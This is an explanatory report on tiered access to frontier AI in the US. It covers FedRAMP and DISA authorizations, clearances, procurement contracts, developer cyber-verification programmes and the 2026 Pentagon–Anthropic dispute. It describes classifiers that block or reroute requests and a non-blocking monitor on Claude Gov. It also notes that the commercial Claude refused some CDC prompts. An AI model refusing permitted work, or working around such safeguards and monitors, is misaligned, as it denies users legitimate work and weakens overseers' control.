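# Tiered access to frontier AI: vendor prequalification, security clearances and verified-user programmes

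## What tiered access means and which gates it combines

Tiered access means giving users different AI capabilities depending on what they have proved about themselves, their purpose or their security. Governments use a form of it when they decide which AI services may handle sensitive data and which people may see that data. AI developers use another form when they withhold some of a model's abilities from ordinary customers and release them to customers they have vetted. By the end of 2026 both forms were in use in the United States, and some companies were involved in both, selling to the government while also controlling their own customers' access.

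A penetration-testing firm breaks into its clients' systems, with their permission, to find weak points before criminals do. Such a firm can buy a paid plan for Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, and use it the same day to review code, patch known flaws or sort security alerts. But when its staff ask Claude to confirm that attackers could exploit a flaw, Anthropic's safeguards may block the request. In April, the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that this had begun happening to security researchers whose tasks had run without trouble days earlier. One of them, Tim Becker, tried to resume several exploit-development sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and got the same error each time.

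Organisations can apply to get past the block through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic checks who the applicant is and what security work it does, then relaxes the safeguards to match. BreachLock, a security-testing vendor, announced that it had been approved as of July 2026. By default, approval covers only work on the firm's own code and infrastructure. Client work, which is most of what such a firm does, needs a second approval, usually on terms under which clients receive finished reports and never prompt the model or see its raw output.

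### Four separate questions

The firm in this example had a paid account and a legitimate purpose, and still could not get the model to do the job. Discussions of restricted AI tend to run together four questions that are better kept apart:

1. Which vendor may sell the model? A government office generally needs a contract or agreement with a vendor before it can buy.
2. Where may the model run? Sensitive government data may go only into computing environments that officials have authorized for it.
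3. Who may use it? This can turn on a person's clearance, employer or job, or on a developer's identity check.
4. What will the model do for that user? Two customers can send the same prompt to the same model and get different results, because the developer applies different safeguards to each.

Passing one of these gates is weak evidence of passing the others. Claude was already running on classified Pentagon networks, inside a toolkit from the software company Palantir, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). But *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that early in 2026 the department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and told personnel to remove its products, a step that a federal district judge ruled illegal in August. The dispute was over contract terms for military use,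 so it concerned the vendor's standing and not the security of the networks.

Good standing with the government also does not determine what a developer will allow. In an October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic told applicants that it is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. A defence contractor's client list could therefore count against its application.

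OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defines access even more narrowly. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes its Trusted Access for Cyber as "a reviewed access program, not the name of a model". Approval for one part of the programme, Daybreak Blue, applies only to a particular person or service, in a particular workspace or project, on a particular model and product. A customer can't get access just by knowing the model's identifier. Approval also affects which requests are refused. When OpenAI offered its GPT-5.5 model through the programme, vetted defenders got fewer refusals on tasks such as malware analysis and patch validation, but the safeguards still blocked credential theft.

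### Impact levels rate data and environments

The usual vocabulary for the second question, in US defence, is the impact level (IL), a category for cloud environments set by the sensitivity of the data they hold. The levels come from the Pentagon's information-technology agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA). DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) lists four:

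- IL2 is for unclassified information that needs no special controls.
- IL4 is for controlled unclassified information, which is government information that a law, regulation or policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard even though it is not classified.
- IL5 is for controlled unclassified information that needs additional protection, and it includes unclassified national security systems.
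- IL6 is for classified information up to Secret, the grade for information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to do serious damage to national security.

Each level is based on the type of information and the harm that a leak, data corruption or an outage would cause. The office that wants the cloud service picks the level, and it may put less sensitive data in a higher-level environment. At IL2, users reach the service over the provider's own internet connection, and the Defense Department relies on the protections the provider gives all its customers. From IL4 upward, the department extends its own network boundary to the provider through a monitored connection, and administrators must be US citizens, nationals or "US persons", which includes permanent residents. IL6 is open only to private Defense Department clouds and government community clouds that stand alone or connect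 to Secret networks.

An impact level such as IL5 reflects the sensitivity of the data an environment is authorized to handle, not what a model can do. In August 2026, Vincent reported that Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok had "cleared" IL5 on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI, meaning that versions of the three could now run in an environment authorized for sensitive unclassified data. The ChatGPT version is meant for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Anthropic, by contrast, at first released its Mythos models only to selected partners because of what they could do in areas like cybersecurity. By late 2026 it was offering them to verified individuals on ordinary paid plans, without using impact levels.

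The same model can therefore run at several levels. In May 2026 the Pentagon approved AI from eight companies, including Google and OpenAI, for networks at IL6 and "IL7". By the end of August, Google and OpenAI each had a model at IL5 as well. Andrew Mapes, the department's acting principal deputy chief digital and AI officer, wanted more models on GenAI.mil "not just at IL5, but IL6 and IL7", as quoted in Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*. Cloud providers can also hold authorizations at several levels. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* lists authorizations at IL2, IL4 and IL5 for its cloud, and one at IL4 for Google Workspace, its office software. A vendor may tailor a product for a given environment, as OpenAI did with its military ChatGPT, but a higher level does not require a stronger or weaker model.

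DISA's guide does not define "IL7". It stops at Secret and leaves missions above that level to other policies. DISA's cloud rules once had a section headed "Beyond Level 6", for classified information above Secret, but DISA removed it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. In May 2026, the Pentagon used "IL7" in its own announcement, and reporters explained the term in different ways. Breaking Defense called it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". Federal News Network wrote that it "supports highly restricted data", a description that fits almost anything on a classified network. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, described IL6 and IL7 together as networks for information up to Secret. That is hard to reconcile with DISA's scheme, in which IL6 already covers information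 up to Secret, leaving nothing for a seventh level. Breaking Defense's description is probably right, though nothing in DISA's guide confirms it.

### Clearances and need to know

The eCFR's *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions*, part of the online edition of the US regulations for contractors, defines the terms that govern access to classified systems. A facility clearance is a government determination that a company is eligible, from a security viewpoint, for access to classified information up to a given level. A personnel clearance is the corresponding determination about an individual. Need to know is narrower than either: someone who already holds the information decides that a particular recipient requires it for a classified contract or programme. An "authorized person" must have eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, so a Secret clearance alone does not entitle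 anyone to a given document or classified AI system.

Under the eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for its own facility clearance, so a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. Its employees cannot see classified information until they and the company have both been found eligible, and the company needs a further approval to store classified material on its premises. An AI vendor therefore needs a facility clearance for any job that requires its staff to see classified information.

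Clearance gating means making a capability available only to people with security clearances, usually inside a classified environment. It is often a side effect of where a model is installed. An agency that installs a model on a Secret network limits it to people who may use that network, whatever the model's abilities. Access is much broader on the unclassified side of GenAI.mil. Mapes described the portal as open to anybody with a Common Access Card, the department's standard identity card, including contractors.

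### Contracts and orders

The instruments for the first question come from procurement. Prequalification means checking a vendor once, in advance, so that buyers can later order from it without repeating the whole check. An ordering contract fixes terms with one or more vendors and leaves purchases to later orders. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, defines task-order contracts for services and delivery-order contracts for supplies in *16.501-1 Definitions*. Neither commits the government to a firm quantity beyond a stated minimum or maximum, so a vendor can hold one and sell very little. *5.703 Definition*, from the same rulebook, counts governmentwide contracts, multi-agency contracts and the Federal Supply Schedules as ordering contracts, whether one vendor holds the contract or many.

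A task order is a purchase of specific services under an existing contract, as in the regulatory definition reproduced in USLegal's *Task Order Law and Legal Definition*.

An other transaction agreement falls outside this system. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that the Defense Department can use one to develop prototypes without the standardized federal acquisition terms. Such agreements are generally exempt from federal procurement laws and regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* (2019). A company working on a classified prototype still needs its clearance, however, because the contractor regulations define a "classified contract" to include any agreement that requires access to classified information.

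### Two senses of "routing"

Writers on this subject use "routing" in two unrelated senses. In procurement, it means sending an order to a vendor. When several vendors hold the same ordering contract, a contracting officer ordinarily gives each a fair opportunity at a task order and then picks one. The officer makes this decision once per purchase and documents it in a contract file.

Routing means that software in an AI developer's product sends a user's request to a different model, usually a weaker one. This happens request by request, in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a case from early 2026. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as highly capable in cybersecurity, so it used automated classifiers to detect high-risk requests and sent them to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in that field. Developers doing ordinary security work could also have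 their requests sent to the older model, and they could regain access to the newer one by joining Trusted Access.

Anthropic built a similar system into Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two models it sold to the general public in 2026. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that classifiers check every request. Requests that touch on offensive hacking techniques go to Claude Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. For customers who connect their own software to Claude, a blocked request stops unless they have configured an automatic fallback.

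Rerouting to a weaker model is only one possible outcome. Under OpenAI's later API rules, in force in November 2026, suspicious cyber traffic instead leads to an error message or a temporary loss of access. A customer that does not give OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users risks losing access for its whole organization.

The table sets each instrument against the four questions. An empty cell means that the instrument leaves the question open.

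| Instrument | Which vendor may sell? | Where may the model run? | Who may use it? | What will it do for the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prequalification, ordering contract or other transaction agreement | Yes | | | |
| Task order | Yes, for one purchase | | | |
| Authorization at an impact level | | Yes | | |
| Facility clearance | In part, for classified work | | In part, for contractor companies | |
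| Personnel clearance with need to know | | | Yes, for classified systems | |
| Developer's verification programme | | | Yes | Yes |
| Classifier that blocks or reroutes requests | | | | Yes |

### A description, not the name of a scheme

"Tiered access" describes several of these schemes, but no official programme combines them all. The word "tier" also means different things in different schemes. DISA is planning a Unified Cloud Marketplace that sorts vendors into three tiers, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology. The first is for the largest cloud companies, and the third is supposed to speed up access to emerging technologies. Anthropic's verification programme also has three tiers, but they sort users, and the third is the hardest to enter. DISA's vendor tiers do not correspond to its impact levels either. MeriTalk reported that draft documents for the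 marketplace call for AI capabilities at every classification and impact level.

The meaning of "access" also varies. In the contractor regulations, it means the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information. In a developer's verification programme, it means getting a model to do work that its safeguards would otherwise block, and that work may not involve any secret information.

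## How vendors are authorized and orders placed: the system built for cloud computing

Federal security offices treat a chatbot running in a company's data centre as a cloud service, so AI developers that want government customers go through a system built for hosted e-mail, storage and databases. The civilian part, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), dates from 2011, and the Defense Department adds its own checks. All of these checks concern how securely a provider handles government data.

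### From a security baseline to an agency's approval

A provider first chooses a baseline, the set of safeguards it must show it meets. FedRAMP's older route, called Rev5 after the fifth revision of the government's catalogue of security controls, had Low, Moderate and High baselines. The provider documents how its service meets each safeguard, an independent assessor tests those claims, and FedRAMP decides whether the service qualifies.

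After FedRAMP certifies a cloud service, each agency that wants to use it must still issue its own authorization to operate. In doing so, an agency official accepts the risk of trusting the service with that agency's data. FedRAMP used to call its own decision an "authorization" too. It switched to "certification" in 2026 to end the confusion, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary of the new rules by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

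FedRAMP also stopped calling its baselines "impact levels", a name easily confused with the Pentagon's IL2 to IL6, and now has four certification classes. The opening dates below for its new application route come from FedRAMP (2026). The sponsorship column follows Continuum GRC's *Navigating FedRAMP's Move to Certification Classes* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide to the position as of March. A sponsor is an agency that wants the service and backs its application.

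| Class | What it replaces | New route opened | Agency sponsor needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "FedRAMP Ready", an entry designation | 3 August 2026 | No |
| B | Low | 31 August 2026 | No |
| C | Moderate | 31 August 2026 | No |
| D | High | Pilot planned for late 2026 | Yes |

### What FedRAMP 20x changed

The new route, FedRAMP 20x, came out of a period when the programme was, by its own account, "operating in crisis" (FedRAMP, 2025). In the autumn of 2024, approvals took more than a year and sometimes nearly two, the programme's Joint Authorization Board had shut down for almost a year, and only a little over 350 services had been approved in 13 years. The programme had new leaders by the time it published this account, and they had some reason to be hard on what they inherited, but about 27 services a year is still very few for the whole federal government.

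In March 2025 the General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, announced the change of direction. The biggest difference is in the evidence providers submit. On the old route they described their safeguards in prose, whereas on 20x they report against Key Security Indicators, which are meant to measure outcomes (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). The indicators cover practices such as logging changes, restricting network traffic and replacing passwords with safer ways of logging in. Continuum GRC counted 56 indicators for Class C.

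Class A requires much less. Under FedRAMP's (2026) rules, an applicant needs a listing in FedRAMP's online marketplace and a recent outside assessment, such as a SOC 2 Type II report (a commercial security audit). The applicant must also address seven of the indicators and submit a package that it has checked itself within the past seven days. A fresh review by a FedRAMP-recognized assessor is optional. Once the service has a federal customer, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher.

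According to its changelog, FedRAMP published criteria for prioritizing AI services in August 2025 and added ChatGPT to the list on 2 September. By November 2026, according to Will, ChatGPT held a Class C certification from the 20x pilot and Google's Gemini for Government held a pilot Class B. Anthropic had a product in the queue with nearly 100 others. Perplexity received the first full Class C certification under the new rules, after which the General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture could use its AI search product.

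Since October 2026 the marketplace has distinguished pilot certifications from full ones. A company that advertises itself as "20x certified" may hold only a pilot certification, because at the time of Will's article only seven Class A services and Perplexity had been certified through the finished process. FedRAMP said agencies already used the pilot products widely, but admitted that it lacked the data to show this properly.

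GovWhitePapers reports 114 authorizations in the first half of 2025, against 49 in all of 2024, and a fall in the average approval time from more than 12 months to five weeks. It credits the new route, 20x, for both changes, but very few of the 114 can have come through 20x, because FedRAMP published the authorization process for the first 20x pilot only on 30 May 2025. If the numbers are right, FedRAMP must mostly have sped up the old route. The first Class A certification under the full version of 20x came more than 17 months after the announcement.

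Certification also brings continuing duties. Under the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which cover both routes, providers must report to FedRAMP and their agency customers every quarter. They must file a first report within 15 minutes for a serious security incident in a Class D service, and give 30 business days' notice before a change that could introduce substantial new security risks. An AI developer that replaces the model behind its service will have to decide whether that counts as such a change. If it does, the developer must wait about six weeks, which is long in an industry that releases new models every few months.

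FedRAMP has shown that it will enforce at least the basic requirement that certified services answer its e-mail. In July 2026 it sent a test message to every certified service. FedRAMP (2026) reported that 652 replied and that it was preparing to revoke the certifications of the 10 that did not.

FedRAMP will stop taking new applications for the old route, Rev5, on 11 June 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026). Existing Rev5 certifications should end by the close of 2028, according to another law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* (2026). On 1 December 2026 FedRAMP gave notice of how it would close out the remaining certifications. It plans to open Class D on 20x in early 2027, so the two routes should overlap by a few months at the highest level. If Class D is delayed by half a year, new providers will have no route to certification at that level for a while.

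### Defence authorization

The Defense Department starts from FedRAMP's work and adds two decisions. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a security requirements guide for cloud providers, sets out both. First, DISA decides whether a service is secure enough for defence data at a given impact level and, if so, grants a provisional authorization. The military office that wants the service then accepts the risk for its own data and issues an authorization to operate, much as a civilian agency does. A companion guide, the Mission Owner guide, is for the defence offices that use cloud services.

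A provisional authorization covers one service, not the company that sells it. An AI company that rents computing from a larger cloud provider therefore needs a separate provisional authorization for its product, even though the product inherits the cloud's security controls. If the cloud loses its authorization, the AI product may lose its own as well.

| Impact level | FedRAMP baseline | What the Defense Department adds |
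|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Moderate | No further assessment of security controls |
| IL4 | Moderate, or High with a lighter review | Defence-specific controls |
| IL5 | High | Defence-specific controls, and more for national security systems |
| IL6 | High | The same, with controls for classified data and clearances for facilities and staff |

At IL2 the acceptance is automatic, and DISA issues no letter. From IL4 upward, a part of the Defense Department must sponsor the service, and an independent assessor tests the extra controls. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a guide by a company that sells pre-authorized hosting, describes this testing as a document review, vulnerability scans and attempted break-ins. DISA's own assessors then estimate the overall risk, and a DISA official signs or refuses the authorization. A service that passes at a high level is automatically authorized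 at the levels below it.

These are the rules as of January 2025. Knox Systems lists a newer edition from December 2025. The January text predates 20x and mentions only Moderate and High baselines, so it doesn't specify whether a 20x Class C certification also qualifies for automatic acceptance at IL2. It also recommends going through the Joint Authorization Board, whose long shutdown had helped put FedRAMP in crisis.

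20x mainly speeds up an AI company's entry to civilian agencies, though it may also help at the lower defence levels. Commercial chatbots on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal run at IL5, which starts from FedRAMP's High baseline. By November 2026, FedRAMP had certified nothing at the High level through 20x.

### Facility clearances and the newcomer's problem

Defence purchasing regulations are harder to satisfy because they require a cloud provider to hold a provisional authorization at the right level before it wins the contract. A bidder without one must show that it can get one in time. A newcomer with a willing sponsor can do this at IL4 or IL5, but it must pay for an assessment without a guaranteed sale.

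At IL6 a second rule also applies. Because the data are classified, the provider needs a facility clearance, which requires a sponsor. In practice, sponsorship begins with a contract that involves classified work. The contract comes with a form, the DD-254, that sets out its security requirements. Once that form is in place, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency can clear the buildings that house the service. DISA can grant the provisional authorization only after the two agencies have then validated the assessor's report together.

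So the company needs the authorization to win the contract, but can't get it without already having a contract. DISA acknowledges in its guide that getting an IL6 authorization before award is "impossible" unless the provider already has its service in a cleared facility because of other contracts.

The Defense Department's chief information officer can waive this requirement. A provider can also install a private copy of its service in a government building, in which case it needs the authorization only before the service goes into use. Or it can begin as a subcontractor to a cleared company willing to sponsor it. Each route depends on the support of someone already inside the system, so a company without that support has no procedure it can start on its own, even if its model is better.

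### The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability

An authorized service still needs a contract that buyers can order from. For defence cloud computing, the main contract is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), which the Pentagon awarded in December 2022 to Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It has a ceiling of $9 billion and covers work from unclassified to top secret.

The four vendors have to compete again for orders. In December 2025, for example, the Navy awarded competitive task orders to Google and Oracle for their basic cloud environments. Six months later it reorganized its buying. Smith (2026) reported in *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders* that each of the four companies now had a single task order covering all of the Navy's use of its cloud. The Navy expects larger volume discounts and faster purchasing, because an office that needs computing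 can draw on an existing order.

The Navy argues that having all four companies available will push them to compete on price and features, and it may be right. But competition is limited to those four, and with large standing orders like these, they seem likely to compete less through separate bids for each job and increasingly through offices choosing from a catalogue.

*DISA eyes more vendors, faster contracts for joint cloud successor* (Albon, 2024) reported in August 2024 that DISA was in the early stages of planning a broader successor. Two years later, *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman, 2026) described the aim as expanding beyond the big four cloud providers. DISA asked for bids in September 2026, according to *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026). The new contract has a $21.6 billion ceiling and a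 ten-year ordering period, and it covers IL2, IL4, IL5, IL6 and top secret work.

Only US-based "hyperscale" cloud companies, which run computing on an enormous scale, may bid. That limits how far the field can widen and excludes AI developers that rent their computing. Such a developer could perhaps sell through one of the winners, since the requirements list a marketplace for third-party products as a desired feature, or through the emerging-technology tier of DISA's wider marketplace. A company that missed the 2022 award will have waited almost four years for the next big competition, longer than many AI companies have had a product to sell.

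### AI Talent 2.0

Artificial Intelligence Talent 2.0 works on a smaller scale. It supplies engineers, data scientists, project managers and others to support government AI projects, but not access to a model.

Its 2020 predecessor had become a bottleneck. According to the Army's explanation, reproduced by IC News, the earlier agreements capped each order at $7.5 million and covered too few kinds of job. Offices elsewhere in the department could not place orders through their own contracting staff, which added reviews and delay. The new version dropped the cap and covered more kinds of job. It also let other agencies place their own orders after a single check by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office that the work falls within the agreement's scope.

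The first round, in May and June 2023, admitted 31 companies, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon starts on-ramp for $249M AI staffing pact*. Any federal agency can use the agreements. Orders may total up to $249 million, and ordering closes on 5 May 2028.

In 2024 the department reopened the competition. Petersen explained in *DOD Expanding Vendor Pool for AI Talent 2.0 Contract Vehicle* that every qualified vendor would receive a basic ordering agreement. Applicants had to demonstrate up to five years of relevant experience and describe how they would run an order with at least ten people anywhere in the country, within a workforce of up to 50 spread across several agencies. A staffing firm that already works for the government can easily meet that second requirement, but a start-up with eight engineers probably can't.

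### One order from start to finish

Suppose a naval supply command wants 12 machine-learning engineers for a year to build a tool that reads maintenance reports and predicts which spare parts will run short. This example is invented, but it follows the rules for AI Talent 2.0 and for defence cloud services.

The command first writes down the requirement, including the skills, location, length of the work and budget. It also decides how sensitive the reports are. They are unclassified but not public, so the command chooses IL4. That choice determines which computing services the engineers may use, so a mistake would be expensive to correct later.

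Next the command asks the Chief Digital and AI Office for a scope check. The order should pass, because the agreement covers building machine-learning models. If the command had asked for 5,000 chatbot licences, the office should have refused, because the agreement is for staff, not software. The government can also reject an order that would use up too much of the $249 million.

The command's own contracting office then invites proposals from companies that hold agreements. A firm outside the pool cannot bid and has to wait for another reopening or subcontract to one of the holders. The contracting officer compares the proposals and awards the task order. Prequalification saves time at this stage because nobody has to check again whether the bidders can staff an AI project.

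If the reports had been classified, the winning company would have needed a facility clearance, and its engineers personal clearances, before seeing them. If it lacked a facility clearance, the command could sponsor it for one, but the work would have to wait. A sensible contracting officer would probably require an existing clearance in the invitation, which would limit bidding to companies that had done classified work before.

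The reports are unclassified, so the engineers can start. They want to use a commercial language model to read them. Suppose the model they prefer has a FedRAMP Class C certification but no provisional authorization from DISA. A civilian agency could approve that service for its own unclassified data, but the naval command cannot use it at IL4. Either the engineers choose a model that DISA has authorized at that level, or the command sponsors the one they prefer and keeps paying 12 people while it waits for DISA.

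Suppose they settle for an authorized model running on one of the four JWCC clouds. The computing comes through the Navy's standing order with that company, so the command doesn't need a new competition. The command's authorizing official still has to examine the finished tool and issue an authorization to operate, because DISA's approval covers only the cloud service, not what the engineers have built on it. The command can load real maintenance reports and start using the tool only after that authorization. If it later adds Secret readiness data, the tool will have to move to an IL6 environment, and the engineers will need clearances after all.

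### Speed for buyers, advantage for incumbents

The argument for this system is that vendors go through the slow checks once. Otherwise, every office buying AI would have to assess the vendor's security and negotiate terms from scratch. But the details matter. A cap on orders and a few extra layers of review were enough to slow down the 2020 staffing agreements, which were supposed to be quick.

It is harder to say how much time the system saves. The Navy's claims about its consolidated orders are expectations. FedRAMP's improvement looks large, but the best-known numbers come from a secondary source that attributes it to the wrong cause. The gains also can't simply be added together, because an office can place an order in weeks and then wait months for an authorization, as the naval command might.

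The advantage to companies that are already prequalified varies a great deal with what the government is buying. In an earlier scheme for testing AI systems, JAIC, then the Pentagon's AI centre, announced agreements with 79 vendors, 44 of them small businesses. AI Talent 2.0 began with 31 companies, and JWCC has four. The barriers to small firms are therefore the cost of running a secure cloud at global scale and, for classified work, the need to have a contract before getting a clearance, rather than prequalification itself.

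FedRAMP 20x has reduced established vendors' advantage at the lowest levels of authorization. A young company with a commercial audit can now reach Class A without an agency sponsor, which the old rules required for full approval. Perplexity's Class C certification suggests that an AI company can go further by the same route. But a company still needs a sponsor at Class D and at IL4, about where the more sensitive government work begins, and by IL6 it also needs a cleared facility.

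An AI developer that does not want to wait can place its product on a cloud that already has the authorizations. Knox Systems, which sells this arrangement, says a vendor can inherit 60% to 80% of the required security controls. The developer gets to market sooner, and the cloud's owner earns money from each newcomer that uses it.

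## AI laboratories enter defence contracts and classified networks, 2025 to 2026

On 1 May 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) began taking pitches for "frontier AI" through its Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, a catalogue of products from which defence offices can buy. This gave AI developers a new way to deal with the Pentagon directly, rather than through a cloud company or contractor that already worked with it.

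### The Tradewinds call

Under CDAO's *Frontier AI Strategic Focus Area*, a vendor submits a five-minute video, which officials assess against a published notice. Passing makes the vendor eligible for a contract but does not guarantee one, nor does it authorize the product to handle government data. Companies with suitable products already in the marketplace did not have to apply again. The application was much lighter than the one for AI Talent 2.0, because the video only had to show that a product was worth buying.

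CDAO defined frontier AI as general-purpose systems near the best current performance on public benchmarks or similar tests. Applicants did not need to have built such a system, so a small firm that sold evaluation software could apply alongside OpenAI. The call covered general chat platforms, applications for particular missions such as logistics or command and control, supporting tools such as test software and guardrails, and specialized computing.

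CDAO expected to award about $50 million across several contracts in the 2025 fiscal year. It would require a facility clearance only if the government decided that a prototype needed one, and the winner might then have to show that it could get and keep the clearance. This helps newcomers, which otherwise need a contract before they can be cleared for IL6 work. But CDAO said it might prefer companies whose products already ran on government networks or had an equivalent authorization to operate, so incumbents kept some of their advantage.

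### Four agreements of up to $200 million

CDAO offered the leading laboratories much larger sums. In June 2025 it awarded OpenAI a $200 million prototype other transaction agreement, with work due to finish in July 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*. On 14 July CDAO (2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the developer of Grok. OpenAI's award was presumably the June agreement. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps with limited supervision.

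The four ceilings total $800 million, 16 times the $50 million estimated for one year of awards under the Tradewinds call. A ceiling is the most the government may spend, so the two figures are not directly comparable. CDAO's announcement does not mention Tradewinds, so it is unclear whether the awards came from the May call. It describes all four as "contract awards" but does not specify whether the other three took the same legal form as OpenAI's.

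OpenAI told DefenseScoop that its project could lead to a follow-on production agreement, and that every use would have to comply with its usage policies, which ruled out developing or using weapons. So OpenAI, at least, believed its agreement left those restrictions in place. Eight months later, the Pentagon refused to accept narrower restrictions from Anthropic.

Anthropic had by then gone further into classified work than the others. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed that intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on partner companies' platforms. It also lists Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance, which the company obtained after 18 months of vetting. At that speed,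 a firm that began the process after winning a Tradewinds award in the summer of 2025 would still be waiting at the end of 2026.

In June 2025 Claude passed the government's security checks and gained authorization at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5. The $200 million agreement followed in July, and in August Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA) to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

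Claude Gov also behaved differently from the commercial product, which has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov had a monitor that recorded risk scores but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The commercial version had already caused problems at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 by refusing some prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix this.

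### GenAI.mil

CDAO was already supplying chat models to senior headquarters through an Army workspace, and to other staff inside existing data systems. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched its GenAI.mil portal for service members and civilian staff. Over 1.3 million people had used it at least once by May 2026, according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

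The Department of War also counted "hundreds of thousands of agents", programs that carry out users' tasks. But one official complained in September 2026 that they could not build agents on the portal or connect it to an e-mail inbox, Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The official paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems. Another official liked the portal so much that they turned away staff whose work had not been through an AI model at least once. Perhaps the agent tools had reached only some users.

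### A call for coding tools, and its cancellation

A 2026 call for AI coding tools, numbered CDAO_26-01, required existing authorizations, which the Tradewinds call had treated as an advantage. The Army's contracting office at Aberdeen Proving Ground published it on 19 February on CDAO's behalf. Army Contracting Command's *Solicitation for AI-Enabled Software Development Coding Tools and Platforms* (2026) sought products for the department's whole developer workforce. The products had to include both an assistant inside the programmer's editor and a command-line agent, and they had to meet FedRAMP High and IL5.

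Responses were due on 6 March, 15 days after publication. A company without those authorizations could not have obtained them in that time. The published summary doesn't specify whether a bidder had to hold them when it applied, but even a later deadline would have favoured companies that had begun the process long before. FedRAMP's faster 20x route could not help because it had certified nothing at the High level. The original notice, Army Contracting Command's *AI-Enabled Software Development Coding Capabilities* (2026), lists no reservation for small businesses.

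The winners would have received a prototype project and possibly a production award, but on 20 April the Army Contracting Command cancelled the call "in its entirety" without selecting anyone. In its notice, the command gave no reason and reminded applicants that the government would not reimburse their submission costs. The call had opened eight days before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, whose Claude Code would have been a natural candidate, but nothing in the notice connects the two events.

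### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The break between the Pentagon and Anthropic grew out of talks in the autumn of 2025 about putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, the restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

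Anthropic's terms for defence users already allowed many uses, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The two remaining bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

Anthropic defended the ban on autonomous killing because it considered Claude too unreliable for a task where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law was not enough protection. It also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it preferred one.

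The Pentagon mainly argued that the government, not a supplier, decides how the armed forces act within the law. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also argued that a supplier hostile to some military uses might alter or disable its model during an operation.

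Michael pointed to two episodes. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. An Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic put into the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later confirmed to the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

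The phone call is the better example, because a commander can't wait for a company to answer. But the call concerned exceptions to two bans, and the Pentagon could have used another product for those purposes. The second episode involved a question, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop anything.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to justify together, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

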